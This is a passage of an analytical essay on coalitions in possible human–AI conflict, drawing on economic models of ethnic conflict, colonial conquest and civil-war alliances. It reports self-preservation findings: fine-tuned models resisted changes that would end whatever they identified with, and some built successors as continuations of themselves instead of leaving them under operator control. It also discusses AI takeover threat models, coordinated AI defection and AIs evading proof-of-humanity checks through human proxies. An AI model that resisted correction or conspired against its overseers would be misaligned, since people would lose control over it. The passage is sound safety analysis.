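Caselli and Coleman's general condition has the same form. They write *z* for the resource per head, *n* for the stronger group's initial share of the population, and *y*<sub>A</sub> and *y*<sub>B</sub> for the private incomes of a member of the stronger and the weaker group. Conflict destroys a fraction δ of income, and passing costs a fraction φ of income. Passing stops when the winners make up a share *z*/(φ*y*<sub>B</sub>) of the population. The stronger group seizes the resource only if both this share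 and *n* are smaller than (1 − δ)*z*/(δ*y*<sub>A</sub> + *z*).

A bigger prize makes fighting more attractive, but it also leads more of the losers to pass into the winning group. If passing costs 2.2 in the example, the 40 will fight over a total of between about 67 and 120 units. Below that range, the gain doesn't cover the cost of fighting, and above it, too many losers pass for fighting to be worthwhile. If nobody can pass, every prize above about 67 is worth fighting for.

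Some conflicts in the model benefit nobody. In the example, the other 60 people have no reason to seize the 100 units, since they would get 1.67 each, or 0.67 after the cost of fighting, which is less than they get in peace. But if whoever moves first takes everything and the 60 expect the 40 to attack, they will strike first, because 0.67 is better than nothing. Caselli and Coleman find the same pattern in an extended version where the weaker group can fight back. Small groups have the most to gain from a seizure because they share it among the fewest people, and large groups may attack them for fear that they will try. A credible promise by the smaller group not to attack would remove this motive.

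### How well the model fits human conflicts

Caselli and Coleman quote an account by the political scientist Donald Horowitz of how English settlers in colonial North America distinguished themselves from the Africans they enslaved. The settlers at first called themselves Christians and the Africans heathens. Then some of the enslaved people became Christians, and baptism threatened to become a way out of bondage. After about 1680 the settlers spoke instead of whites and blacks, a distinction based on skin color, which people could not change as they could their religion.

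Most markers are less reliable. In an experiment in Uganda by Habyarimana and colleagues, members of the largest ethnic group, the Baganda, looked at images of strangers. They recognised other Baganda about 70% of the time, but also mistook about 20% of outsiders for Baganda. People exploit such errors for safety as well as for gain. Some Tamil families near Colombo, in Sri Lanka, gave their children Sinhalese names so that rioters would not identify them.

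Caselli and Coleman concede that nobody has measured the cost of passing well enough to test the model directly. Some of their examples have other explanations. During the Rwandan genocide of 1994, killers identified Tutsis partly by height and build, and killed many Hutus who were tall or thin. Caselli and Coleman take this as a sign that the killers wanted to enforce a group boundary and were not acting out of hatred. But killers driven by hatred would have made the same mistakes if they couldn't check a stranger's ancestry.

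Posner cites an early draft of the model as an example of the view that the degree of cultural difference decides which divisions matter. The Chewas and Tumbukas are evidence against that view, because the difference between them is the same in both countries. Their case shows that we can't predict a conflict from which boundary is hardest to cross alone. It doesn't refute the model, though, because the model allows for either peace or conflict where it is equally hard to pass as a member of the other group, depending on the size of the groups and the prize.

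### Passing between humans and AIs

In the experiments on race and alliances by Kurzban and colleagues, shirts could mark who was on which team. Caselli and Coleman (2006), in an earlier version of their paper, remark that outside the laboratory people can change the colour of their shirt but not of their skin. Face to face, the species marker is even harder to shed than skin colour, because an AI has no human body and a needle or an X-ray would reveal even the most lifelike humanoid robot. If people handed out everything of value in person, the species boundary would be easier to police than any competing boundary.

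Online, the marker is very easy to fake. An AI can write, speak and appear on a screen as a person. A human can also pose as an AI, and in the bargaining game run by Godazgar and colleagues, a label on the screen was enough to get people treated as AIs. So how useful the species boundary is to the winners depends on what they want to keep for themselves. A government that reserved farmland or places in a bomb shelter for humans could require people to claim them in person. Reserving bank accounts, rented servers or remote jobs would be much harder.

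Winners can pay to make passing harder. Caselli and Coleman mention party membership as an artificial marker for groups that lack a natural one, and a government could likewise issue proof of humanity to anyone who registered in person. But an AI with money could hire someone to register and act on its behalf, and that person, being human, would pass every test. To catch them, the government would have to ask whom they worked for, and it would then be policing a boundary between coalitions that both include humans.

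If AIs won and wanted to exclude humans, they could set tasks that no unaided human could finish in time, such as answering a thousand questions in a minute. A human with a loyal AI could still pass. Humans and AIs would both, therefore, find it easiest to cross the species boundary with help from someone on the other side, and each such partnership makes species a less reliable sign of who is allied with whom.

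Between two mixed sides, passing could encourage conflict, the opposite of its effect in the model. An AI from the losing side could easily offer its services to the winners, because a copy that has changed owners may look exactly like one that hasn't. In the model, newcomers only make everyone's share smaller. But an AI that works for whoever runs it and wants nothing for itself adds to what there is to share. The winners would welcome it, and the prospect of capturing the other side's AIs might even be a reason to fight. That changes if the AI wants property or power of its own, or is secretly still loyal to its old side.

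### When one group can copy itself

Posner takes the size of each group from national statistics, and in Caselli and Coleman's model a group grows only when people from another group pass as members. A group of AIs can also grow by making copies, as long as it has the chips and electricity to run them.

How copying affects the incentives depends on whether each copy expects a share. Suppose the group of 40 in the example is made up of AI instances and doubles to 80 before the fight. If every instance wants its own share, victory brings 1.25 each, or 0.25 after subtracting losses from fighting. Peace would now give each of the 140 parties 0.71, so copying has made attacking worse than peace. But if the copies want nothing for themselves, the original 40 still get 2.5 each from victory and have twice as many fighters. Human groups that add fighters must also share the winnings with more people.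 Riker's size principle depends on this trade-off, which disappears for a group that can add fighters without adding claimants.

A count of instances is therefore a poor measure of an AI group's size. The group's share of computing power, money and weapons would be more useful, and the group can't raise that share simply by copying itself. Riker's theory allows some members to count for more than others. A member that outweighs all the rest together forms a winning coalition alone. An AI in that position would need no human or AI allies, and under the size principle it would have no reason to share the winnings with other AIs.

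When numbers decide the outcome, as in an election, copying AIs would make the result meaningless. If every instance had a vote, whoever owned the most hardware could create a majority in an afternoon. Banda, by contrast, spent decades enlarging the Chewa group, and much of that growth was only on paper. Even people who wanted AIs to have a say would have good reason not to give each instance a vote, and this would create a legal boundary between humans and AIs for reasons unrelated to dislike of AIs.

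Copying also makes pre-emption more tempting. The groups in Caselli and Coleman's model don't grow while they wait, but an AI that is weak today could be much stronger after one large purchase of chips. It might promise not to expand, but if its opponents couldn't verify this, they might attack while they still had the advantage, even if the AI had never intended to attack them.

### When the prize depends on who takes part

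In the worked example there are 100 units to share whatever happens. Riker's zero-sum condition is a similar simplification, and the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued at the time that pure conflict is fairly rare in politics. In Caselli and Coleman's model, conflict destroys a fixed fraction of the resources, but the fraction doesn't depend on how much the losers used to contribute.

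Humans and AIs would probably produce less if one group excluded the other. If the 40 can produce only 50 units without the other 60, seizing everything brings them 1.25 each, or 0.25 after losses from fighting, so they will keep the peace even if nobody can change sides. As long as AIs need people to build and repair their machines, and people need AIs to run their businesses, each group has this reason not to exclude the other. A group loses some of this protection if the other learns to do without it. AIs that could run mines, factories and power stations alone would lose no output by excluding humans.

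Caselli and Coleman expect economic growth to reduce ethnic conflict, because wealth shifts from land and minerals, which a group can seize, to skills, which it can't. They point to South Africa, where mineral sales fell from 25% of national income in 1980 to 11% in 1994, when apartheid ended. Advanced AI could reverse this shift. If machines did most of the work, most income would come from chips, data centres and power plants, which an army can capture much as it can a mine. In the model, having that much wealth to seize leads to peace if the losers can easily pass as members of the winning group, but makes a fight more likely if they can't.

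## Conquest and civil war as test cases

Colonial conquerors mostly fought for wealth they could seize, such as land, precious metals and other people's labour. Writers on AI risk use these wars to support opposite predictions, and each reading fits some of the cases. Some point out that the European powers fought one another constantly and still divided Africa among themselves, and they expect rival AIs to reach a similar settlement at humanity's expense. Others reply that the colonisers were racing one another, and that indigenous nations allied with some of them against others.

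### Who took Tenochtitlan

In 1519 the Spaniard Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico with about 500 men. Three allied cities, Tenochtitlan, Tetzcoco and Tlacopan, dominated much of the region and collected tribute from it. Their alliance is usually called the Aztec Empire, and the people of Tenochtitlan were the Mexica. LAist reports an estimate by the scholar Barbara Mundy that about 20 indigenous soldiers marched with Cortés for every Spaniard when he first reached Tenochtitlan. The Mexica drove him out in the summer of 1520. He returned the next year with a much larger force and took the city after a 75-day siege, according to Origins' *The Fall of Tenochtitlan*.

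The historian Matthew Restall (2021) writes in *The three greatest myths of the Fall of Tenochtitlán* that fewer than 1% of the besiegers were Spanish. He puts the number of Spaniards at the end of the siege at about 1,000. Estimates of their indigenous allies range from 80,000 to 200,000, which would make the Spanish share about 0.5% to 1.2%.

The best-known allies came from Tlaxcala, a state that the empire had surrounded but never conquered. The Tlaxcalans fought Cortés when he arrived in September 1519, then joined him. In *Native conquistadors* (Oxford University Press, 2021), the archaeologist David Carballo credits them with providing tens of thousands of seasoned warriors, food, local knowledge and a refuge. They had good reasons to want the empire gone. *Indigenous Tlaxcala* (Indigenous Mexico) describes constant war, which the Tlaxcalans had come to hate, and a blockade that kept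 out salt, feathers and precious stones.

Other allies had their own aims, as the historian Federico Navarrete explains in *Cómo funcionaba la coalición interétnica que conquistó México-Tenochtitlan* (2021). Chalco wanted to undo a conquest 50 years old, and Huexotzinco a more recent one. Tetzcoco's leaders saw a chance to gain power at their partners' expense. Beating the Mexica was almost the only thing they all agreed on. Navarrete doubts that Cortés really commanded them, since he depended on them for food. Cortés wanted to attack the capital directly, but the allies proposed or imposed a series of campaigns to cut off its tribute first. Navarrete's *La guerra según los indígenas conquistadores* (2021) adds that after the retreat of 1520, Tlaxcala's rulers demanded better terms before they would feed the wounded Spaniards.

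Even families split. When the Spaniards approached Tetzcoco, its ruler Coanacoch fled to Tenochtitlan, while several of his brothers and half-brothers joined Cortés (Brian, Benton and García Loaeza, *The Native Conquistador*, 2015). Loyalty also depended on who seemed to be winning. In late June 1521, the defenders killed more than a dozen Spaniards and captured 68, and tens of thousands of Cortés's allies went home. Restall writes that they returned in July, once the defenders were starving and in retreat.

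Mexico News Daily's *Tlaxcala's role in the Conquest led to ongoing cultural repercussions* points out that the Tlaxcalans had no "pan-indigenous" identity to betray, though later generations called them traitors. Indigenous peoples did not form a single coalition, and before 1519 hardly anyone had reason to classify people as "indigenous" at all.

The siege did not have mixed sides in the strict sense, because all the Spaniards fought on one side. Indigenous people fought on both, so knowing that a fighter was indigenous hardly helped to tell which side he was on. The equivalent with AI would be a few AI systems and their many human allies attacking other humans who had no AIs. A war with AIs on both sides would look more like the wars between Britain and France in North America, where each empire had Native American allies.

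### What the allies got for it

Tlaxcala did better than most. It kept a degree of self-government as a recognised "Indian Republic" for the rest of the sixteenth century, and its soldiers took part in Spanish conquests from Central America to what is now the south-western United States. The Newberry Library's *The Persistence of Nahua Culture* describes Tlaxcalans defending their position for centuries by reminding the Spanish crown of their services, but they eventually lost their privileges.

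Other allies gained less from their help. In 1560 the town council of Huexotzinco wrote to the king of Spain that its people had been his most useful allies, that they deserved lower taxes, and that the Tlaxcalans had received too much of the credit. The crown rewarded Cortés with several encomiendas, grants of indigenous people's labour and tribute. He took the deposed rulers of the three imperial capitals as hostages on an expedition to Honduras and had them hanged during the journey.

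This would have been hard to foresee in August 1521. The Aztec empire had collapsed, and Restall thinks Tetzcoco and Tlaxcala were the states best placed to take over the region. The wars of conquest went on for another 26 years, and Spaniards remained a minority in their own armies. Spain's indigenous allies also had a different idea of what a victor does. Carballo explains that a dominant city in central Mexico taxed its subjects but did not try to run their politics or religion, whereas Spain was beginning to impose direct rule. Over the following century, smallpox and later epidemics killed most of the indigenous population, regardless of which side they had fought on.

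So being indigenous did little to predict which side someone took in 1521, but it strongly predicted whether they would live under foreign rule in 1600. Mexico shows that a category can lose as a whole even when most, or nearly most, of its members who fought were on the winning side. This is a reason not to take reassurance from the prospect of humans and AIs fighting on the same side, as people who expect it sometimes do.

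The mixed coalition made the loss possible. Brian and colleagues argue that so few Europeans could hardly have subdued the region if its peoples had united against them. But Tlaxcala did not necessarily choose badly. If it had refused, Cortés might have found other allies, and Tlaxcala might have ended up with the same foreign rulers and none of the privileges. A government offered an alliance by a powerful AI could face the same choice. Refusing would protect humanity only if enough other governments refused too.

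### Conquest as a model for AI takeover

In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo uses the conquest of Mexico and two others to argue that an AI could take over the world without being stronger than everyone else combined. Francisco Pizarro arrived in the Inca empire with 168 soldiers in 1532, during a civil war and an epidemic, and later took the capital with the help of some Inca generals. Afonso de Albuquerque, who also relied on local allies, had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers.

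Kokotajlo attributes these successes to somewhat better technology combined with greater strategic and diplomatic skill. He stresses that he is not a historian and that the cases prove nothing about AI. But he suggests imagining a war of "humans vs. humans-with-AI-advisers" rather than one between humans and robots. The second group wins, and by the end the advisers are in charge, using humans who obey them to put down those who don't. The sides in this war are not divided by species, although AIs end up ruling.

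Navarrete's account casts doubt on the claim about skill. Cortés learned everything he knew about Mexican politics through his interpreter Malintzin, from allies and others who wanted something from him, so it is hard to see how he could have understood it better than they did. If the allies were using him as much as he was using them, his success is weaker evidence that a cleverer newcomer can manipulate its hosts. Some readers of the essay also objected that disease explains much of the conquerors' success. Kokotajlo replies that disease played no part in Albuquerque's success, and that in Mexico smallpox struck Cortés's allies as well as his enemies. This is a reasonable answer for the siege, but it leaves open how much the later epidemics helped Spain dominate its former allies.

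The conquerors were not united either. Cortés had defied the governor of Cuba, who sent a force twice the size of Cortés's to arrest him. Cortés defeated it and took the survivors into his army. Pizarro's men later fought a civil war in Peru. Kokotajlo infers that AIs could likewise compete fiercely with one another and still conquer the world. He asks why no local ruler exploited the Spaniards' quarrels and prevailed, and answers that the Spaniards were presumably united "in the ways that mattered".

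One possible reason the Spaniards could quarrel without undoing the conquest is that they shared a superior. Cortés disobeyed a governor but wrote repeatedly to the king for approval, and the king could reward or punish either man. After Tenochtitlan fell, Tlaxcala and Tetzcoco had no comparable authority of their own to settle their disputes. Spain could also keep sending people and ships, while the indigenous population shrank. Rival AIs with different owners would not automatically share a superior, so they would need some other way to keep their quarrels from giving humans an opening.

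### Rivals who shared the spoils

The partition of Africa is the clearest case of rivals finding such a way. Between November 1884 and February 1885, representatives of 14 states, nearly all of them European, met in Berlin. No African ruler took part. The conference set rules for claiming territory on the coast, and the powers then drew most of the borders through a long series of treaties. Britain and France came close to war in 1898, when their forces confronted each other at Fashoda in Sudan, but France backed down. By 1914 European states controlled almost the whole continent without having gone to war with one another over any of it. Britain did fight the Boer republics, whose white population was largely of Dutch descent.

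Yet many soldiers in the conquering armies were not European. At the battle of Omdurman in 1898, roughly two-thirds of the British commander's troops were Egyptian or Sudanese. European governments cooperated as a group while their African subjects and allies fought on both sides, which is close to what happened in Mexico.

In 1900 the Boxers, a movement hostile to foreigners and to Chinese Christians, besieged the foreign legations in Beijing with the support of the imperial court. Austria-Hungary, Britain, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, Russia and the United States jointly sent troops, broke the siege and imposed a huge indemnity on China. The alliance included Japan, so the conflict did not set Europeans against everyone else. China was also divided. Thousands of Chinese Christians sheltered with the foreigners, Britain had a regiment of Chinese soldiers, and the governors of several southern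 provinces ignored the court's declaration of war and made their own arrangements with the foreign consuls.

The alliance did not last. Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, largely over Manchuria and Korea, and by the end of 1917 Germany and Austria-Hungary were at war with the other six. The Chinese government, however, was still paying the indemnity. Rival AIs could likewise do humans lasting harm even if they trusted one another only long enough to divide whatever humans could no longer defend.

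### Gaining time by choosing an ally

Some weaker nations benefited from rivalry between stronger ones. For about half a century after 1701, the Haudenosaunee (Iroquois), a confederacy in what is now New York State, stayed largely neutral between Britain and France, and both courted them with trade and gifts. After Britain conquered French Canada in 1760, the British commander had less need of Native American goodwill and cut back on presents and gunpowder, which helped cause a large uprising further west.

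The confederacy then split over the American War of Independence. Most of its nations sided with Britain, but many of the Oneida fought for the Americans. As with Tlaxcala, siding with the winner did not protect the Oneida, who had signed away most of their land to New York by 1788.

Emperor Menelik II of Ethiopia obtained rifles from Italy and France, among others, and used them to defeat an Italian invasion at Adwa in 1896. Ethiopia stayed independent for another 40 years, until Italy invaded again. Siam, now Thailand, gave up territory to both Britain and France but never became a colony, partly because each preferred an independent state to a border with the other.

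In all these cases, the weaker nation had something to offer or withhold, such as fighters, trade or a convenient location, and it lost leverage when one rival left the contest. If humans tried to play AIs off against each other, their leverage would similarly depend on how long the AIs stayed evenly matched. Half a century of rivalry gives a human government a long time to prepare, but AIs that can copy themselves or improve quickly might settle their contest much sooner.

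### Alliances that follow power

Colonial wars involved strangers from another continent, who might have been unusually easy to mistake for useful allies. In civil wars, the parties generally know one another well, and they still change sides. In *Alliance Formation in Civil Wars*, the political scientist Fotini Christia (2012) studied Afghanistan and Bosnia in detail and tested her conclusions on 53 multiparty civil wars. She found that alliances depended mainly on relative power rather than on shared religion, language or ethnicity.

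In her theory, each group wants a coalition just large enough to win, as in Riker's size principle. But it also fears what a stronger partner will do after victory, because nobody can enforce promises made during the war. A junior partner may therefore desert a winning coalition and prolong the war. Alliances change most often when the parties are evenly matched, since a single battle can then tip the balance. Groups also break up from within, because defeats usually hurt some factions more than others, and those that suffer most may leave or overthrow the leadership.

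In the wars Christia studied, alliances changed about once every three years on average, and an average of 46% of the original parties in a war split. In Afghanistan, the Uzbek commander Abdul Malik helped the Taliban enter the north in 1997, then turned on them. According to MIT News' *How civil wars evolve*, he and his followers joined two other ethnic groups and drove the Taliban out.

Leaders explain such changes to their followers by pointing to some feature of identity that they share with their new allies but not with their new enemies, and they drop it when the alliance ends. A government allied with an AI might say that both of them valued order, or that they had the same culture because the AI learned from that country's books. If the government later joined others against the AI, it could appeal to common humanity. Neither explanation would be good evidence of why the government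 had chosen that side.

Christia's main argument is that ethnicity and religion hardly change during a war, so they can't explain why alliances do. This seems right, but a fixed difference could still make some alliances likelier or longer-lasting than others, even if power explains the timing of each change. Christia also argues that identity matters within groups, because warring parties form from groups with a shared identity, and factions of one group trust one another more than allied groups do. So her findings count against a permanent alliance of all humans or all AIs, but they don't show whether each party would include both humans and AIs to begin with. Even if humans and AIs formed separate armies, those armies could ally in any combination.

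Her theory also suggests that a government with a much stronger AI partner would have reason to leave the alliance before the final victory. Cortés's allies stayed, perhaps because the Spaniards did not look like the stronger partner in 1521.

### People who fight for the other side

Individuals also cross ethnic lines, and not only because their leaders do. In *Ethnic Defection in Civil War*, Kalyvas (2008), like Brubaker, objects to treating an ethnic group as a single actor. He finds that ethnic defection is more common than people think, and that its best predictors are how much territory each side controls and how violent the insurgents have been. People work with whichever side controls the place where they live, even if they opposed it at first, and some want revenge for what their own side did to them.

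Kalyvas emphasises that defection also requires an organisation that wants defectors and can use them. *Militias as a Tool for Encouraging Ethnic Defection*, a study of Iraq and Sudan, argues that governments often set up militias to attract defectors, not just to manage existing ones. Rivalry within a group creates further recruits. In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, Staniland (2012) argues that Sunni insurgents in Iraq joined forces with the state because of deadly fighting among insurgent factions, and he examines the same mechanism in Kashmir and Sri Lanka.

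An AI's nearest equivalent to territory is probably the hardware it runs on, so Kalyvas's finding somewhat supports the idea that an AI will side with whoever controls its machines. By the same logic, people who depend on an AI for food and electricity may work for it. A government that wanted AIs to desert a hostile AI coalition would also need to offer them something, such as a guarantee not to delete them. Revenge is harder to apply to AIs, because we don't know whether an AI would resent an attack by other AIs the way an Iraqi villager might resent the murder of a brother.

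### Do cross-cutting divisions prevent war?

These studies mostly concern what people do once a war has begun. Researchers have also studied whether civil war is less likely in societies whose divisions cut across one another. Someone who shares a religion with one set of neighbours and a similar income with another has ties on both sides of most quarrels. Rebels are also harder to recruit from an ethnic group that includes both rich and poor people or is scattered across the country.

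The political scientists Joshua Gubler and Joel Selway tested this in 2012 with data from more than 100 countries. They estimated that civil war was on average nearly 12 times less likely in countries where class, region and religion cut across ethnicity than in similar countries where these divisions all coincided.

That is a very large effect, but civil wars are rare, so estimates of their causes are sensitive to a few cases. Causation may also run in the other direction, because violence drives people to areas where their own group is the majority, and discrimination makes some groups poor.

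If the finding applied to AIs, much would depend on which other divisions matched the species boundary. Species would coincide with wealth and legal status if humans owned everything and the law gave AIs no way to complain. If instead some AIs had property and others did not, and both kinds worked in firms with human partners, a quarrel about taxes or wages would put humans and AIs on both sides. This might make a war between humans and AIs less likely, but it wouldn't rule out a war between two mixed coalitions.

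### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Spaniards and Mexicans belonged to the same species and needed the same food and water, so Tlaxcala's rulers could bargain with the retreating Spanish army by withholding food. Humans can do something similar to an AI by withholding electricity or chips, but only until it has its own supply. Shared biology also let smallpox spread from the Spaniards to the Mexicans, whereas an AI will not infect humans through contact.

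The two peoples could also have children together. Tlaxcala's rulers offered their daughters in marriage to seal the alliance, according to University of Texas Libraries' *Invasion of Mexico*. Malintzin and a daughter of the emperor Moctezuma both married Spaniards, and their children became Spanish grandees, according to the historian Camilla Townsend in Mexico News Daily's *Fifth Sun, a history of the Aztecs*. Marriage gave some of the conquered a place among the conquerors and, over time, made the boundary between the two groups less clear. Humans and AIs can own companies together or work for the same government, but they can't have descendants who belong to both groups.

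Conquerors usually wanted the conquered to work. An encomienda was worthless without people, so even brutal Spanish landlords had some reason to keep their workers alive. AIs that could run an economy without people would not have that reason to keep humans alive, so defeat could be worse for humans than the Spanish conquest was for the people of Mexico.

Other differences favour humans. AI developers build and train their systems and can test them before giving them any power, although these tests are far from reliable. The Tlaxcalans had no comparable influence over the Spaniards or insight into their intentions. Humans today also have an idea of humanity as a group, which the peoples of Mexico lacked in 1519, and they have centuries of such conquests to learn from. A government considering an alliance with an AI could, for example, study what happened to Tlaxcala.

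## What counts as one AI, or one group of AIs

A government that made a pact with "an AI" would find it harder to say who had agreed to it than if it had allied with another state. When Tlaxcala's rulers allied with Cortés, they could commit their state's army. An AI's promise might come from one running copy while millions of other copies of the same model worked for other customers, including some of the government's enemies. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) describe the same problem in law. When an AI defrauds or injures someone, a court must first establish which AI did it, which is hard because AIs can copy themselves, split and merge. Even today, a seemingly single AI agent often combines several instances of several models.

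We need to know what counts as one AI before asking whether AIs would unite. Barnett complains that many scenarios skip this question and treat large numbers of AI copies as one agent.

### Five candidates

In *The Pando Problem* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit compares AI systems to Pando, a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that share one root system. Each tree can be felled while the others stay standing, yet the grove is arguably a single organism. The question of what counts as one individual hardly arises for humans, because a person's body, memories and motives normally stay together, but in AI systems they can be separated.

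The smallest unit that could count as one AI is the instance, and the next is the model with all its copies. A third is the persona, the character that a developer trains a model to play, such as Anthropic's Claude. Kulveit points out that the same weights (the numbers a model learns in training) could support both a polite Claude and a sneaky character called Fraud. Someone with enough examples of Claude's behaviour could also probably train a different model to play Claude. The fourth candidate is the lineage, and the fifth is the fleet, all the AI systems that one developer or state runs, whatever models they use.

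Developers can train different models into something like a single agent. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* gives the example of Claude and GPT taking turns in a conversation while their trainers reward them as if they were one player. Conversely, if several players run on the same model but earn separate rewards, their training gives them no direct incentive to help one another.

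Each way of defining one AI, or one group of AIs, suggests a different loyalty. Suppose an army runs a copy of a company's model at army headquarters, and enemy troops capture the building with the machines still running.

| In-group of the captured copy | What the members share | What the copy would do |
|---|---|---|
| Instance | One running process and its memory | Work for its captors if they keep it running |
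| Model | The same weights | Do whatever helps the other copies, on either side |
| Persona | A trained character | Act in character until its captors train it to play another |
| Lineage | Shared training or descent | Favour related models, including any its captors have built from its outputs |
| Fleet | One operator | Stay loyal to the army that lost it |

An AI might also have no in-group at all, in which case none of these predictions would hold.

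### What models identify with

Researchers have begun to test what AI models take themselves to be. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) fine-tuned five models, training them further on a small set of examples. Each model learned to describe itself in one of five ways: as its weights, a single instance, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The 1,200 training dialogues for each version covered only what the model was and when it would cease to exist, with no wishes or value judgments.

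Each version became more likely to reject a change that would end whatever it identified with. The increase was 52 percentage points for models that identified with their instance, 45 points for those that identified with their weights, and only 8 points for those that identified with their goal. The models mostly became more willing to accept other changes.

Hao and Ho also asked the models about copies of themselves.

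| What the model identified with | Said an identical copy was itself | Would let an identical copy replace it | Would let an unrelated model replace it | Approved making a needless copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | under 1% | 47% | 58% | 15% |
| Weights | 70% | 74% | 18% | 53% |
| Family | 39% | 74% | 28% | 42% |
| Goal | 80% | 95% | 52% | 43% |
| Preferences | 83% | 84% | 13% | 45% |
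| Instance | 0% | 11% | 5% | 24% |

Without added training, the models almost never regarded a copy as themselves, which counts against assuming that copies naturally see themselves as one agent. But a small amount of training was enough to change this, so a developer could unintentionally make copies identify with one another, for example by training a model to describe itself as a family.

Some versions also favoured their own kind when Hao and Ho asked them to configure a more capable successor. The original models left the successor under the operator's control in 96% of answers. Versions that identified with their family, goal or preferences made the successor a continuation of themselves in 43% to 48% of answers.

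These were multiple-choice answers about hypothetical situations, and Hao and Ho trained each version only once. None of the scenarios set a copy against the model's own user, so a model that calls a copy "me" might still try to beat that copy when a user asks.

A single line of instructions can also change what a model identifies with. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) told GPT-4o either that it was ChatGPT or that it was Gemini, and the model associated positive words with whichever name they had given it. An army that captured an AI might tell it that it had always been on that army's side, but we don't know whether this would change what the AI did in a war.

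### Would powerful AIs be much alike?

If all powerful AIs were nearly the same, our choice of unit would matter less. In 2020 the AI researcher Evan Hubinger argued that they probably would be. He expected the developer of a powerful system to deploy many copies of it instead of training a new system for each use, because copies are cheap. Most other organisations would find it cheaper to buy or license that system than to build a rival. Those that did build one, such as a state that didn't want to depend on another state's AI, would copy the method that worked, because a failed training run is expensive. The first systems would then help build later ones, which would tend to have similar aims. By the time smaller and more reckless developers could build such systems, they would be too far behind to matter.

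Hubinger concludes that either nearly all powerful AIs will be aligned with the people they work for, or nearly all will be misaligned. A war between people with aligned AIs and a group of misaligned AIs would then be unlikely. If the AIs were all misaligned, their similarity would help them coordinate, and they could wait for the best moment to turn on people together, in a conflict along the species boundary. If they were all aligned, conflicts would have humans and AIs on each side, and Hubinger accepts that these rival groups would still have to bargain with each other.

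One commenter asked in what way the AIs would be alike. The commenter said developers might use the same algorithms but fine-tune their systems on very different data, which could affect whose interests they served. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system mostly tells it which task to do and does not change whether it really tries to do it. The commenter also objected that humans are built very much alike and still fail to cooperate.

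Other commenters discussed what a faction of AIs would need, and one compared AIs to Second World War fighter planes. The Messerschmitt 109, the Spitfire and the Zero were all metal monoplanes, because rivals in the same contest tend to arrive at similar designs. The comparison supports Hubinger's prediction that AIs will be alike, but these planes fought on opposing sides, so similarity need not lead to an alliance.

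Another commenter replied that if the AIs in a faction have aims of their own, something must align those aims. That may be easier than aligning an AI with human values. For instance, an AI that cared only about making money might be able to build others that helped it do so. The first commenter thought a faction could function with less agreement, as armies do despite spies and unwilling soldiers.

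They also disagreed about the aims of AIs whose training had gone wrong. The second commenter expected these aims to be more or less random, which would give disloyal AIs little reason to unite. Hubinger expected similar training to produce similar aims, because each system would learn a simplified version of what its developers wanted. But similar aims can also make AIs rivals, as when two AIs each want to control as much money as possible.

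### The market in 2026

Hubinger's forecast has held up only in part. At the end of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the top of the field, and Chinese developers are some months behind. The cost of training has not led everyone to license one system. But most customers share a small number of models, and Kulveit notes that developers train their leading models in fairly similar ways.

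How alike these models are depends on what we compare. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), 25 models from seven developers played 38 games from economics. They were about equally good at coordinating but differed widely in the prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by exploiting the other but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. Cooperation in that game ranged from 1.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer predicted its cooperation better than its size or generation did.

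This is some evidence for treating the developer as a unit, but a developer's models can change quickly. Cooperation among OpenAI's smaller models fell from 50.3% to 1.5% over four generations, while in Google's Flash series it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. Size also matters, since the larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48.4% of the time. A government that trusted one generation of a developer's models would have to test the next generation separately.

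### Descent through distillation

A company can also build a model related to one it doesn't own. It does this by distillation, which means training its own model on the other model's outputs. In September 2026 US agencies accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on a large scale. Related models can therefore belong to different states. If similar AIs were loyal to each other, a Chinese army might worry that its AI would side with the American model it had learned from, and an American army might worry that its AI would side with the Chinese one.

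Distillation passes on behaviour without copying the weights. A student model that imitates its teacher's conversations may pick up some of its manners and opinions, which the company can alter with further training. The student may also call itself by its teacher's name, but that would be weak evidence of attachment, since GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash both answered Claude 2.0 when Lehr and colleagues asked them which version of Claude they were.

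A student model can sometimes pick up traits from its teacher that nobody can see in the training data. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025), who told a teacher model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue sequences of numbers. Students trained only on those numbers sometimes became fond of cats. Loyalty to a lineage could conceivably spread in the same way. But Cloud and colleagues didn't find the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models, as they normally do when one company distils another's model. The title of the 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added weights. If that is right, the effect may not occur in training that adjusts all of a model's weights.

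### Whether resemblance makes for loyalty

AI models often cooperate more with players they are told are similar to them. Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, told nine models how similar they were to the other player in a prisoner's dilemma. Eight of the nine almost never cooperated when the instructions did not mention similarity. When the instructions did mention it, six models never cooperated at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, and most of the increase had occurred by 60% to 80%. GPT-5.4 mini never cooperated. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity, but stopped cooperating as similarity rose further.

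The models' written reasoning was mostly about their own payoff. Suppose two players get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. If only one cooperates, that player gets 0 and the other gets 3. One player plans to cooperate but considers switching, and believes there is a probability *b* that the other would switch too. Switching would bring 1 point with probability *b* and 3 points otherwise, or 3 − 2*b* on average. If *b* is more than one half, this is less than the 2 points from mutual cooperation. Kundu and colleagues derive the same threshold for their game. Philosophers disagree about whether this reasoning is sound, because neither player's choice causes the other's.

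A player who reasons in this way would cooperate with an unrelated model that thought as it did, and exploit a copy that it expected to choose differently. Kundu and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Za, Panos and Cuheln, who found that cooperation depended on whether models expected to reason alike, not on whether they were the same model. A distilled student might therefore cooperate with its teacher if the two reasoned alike, but their shared descent would give it no further reason to do so.

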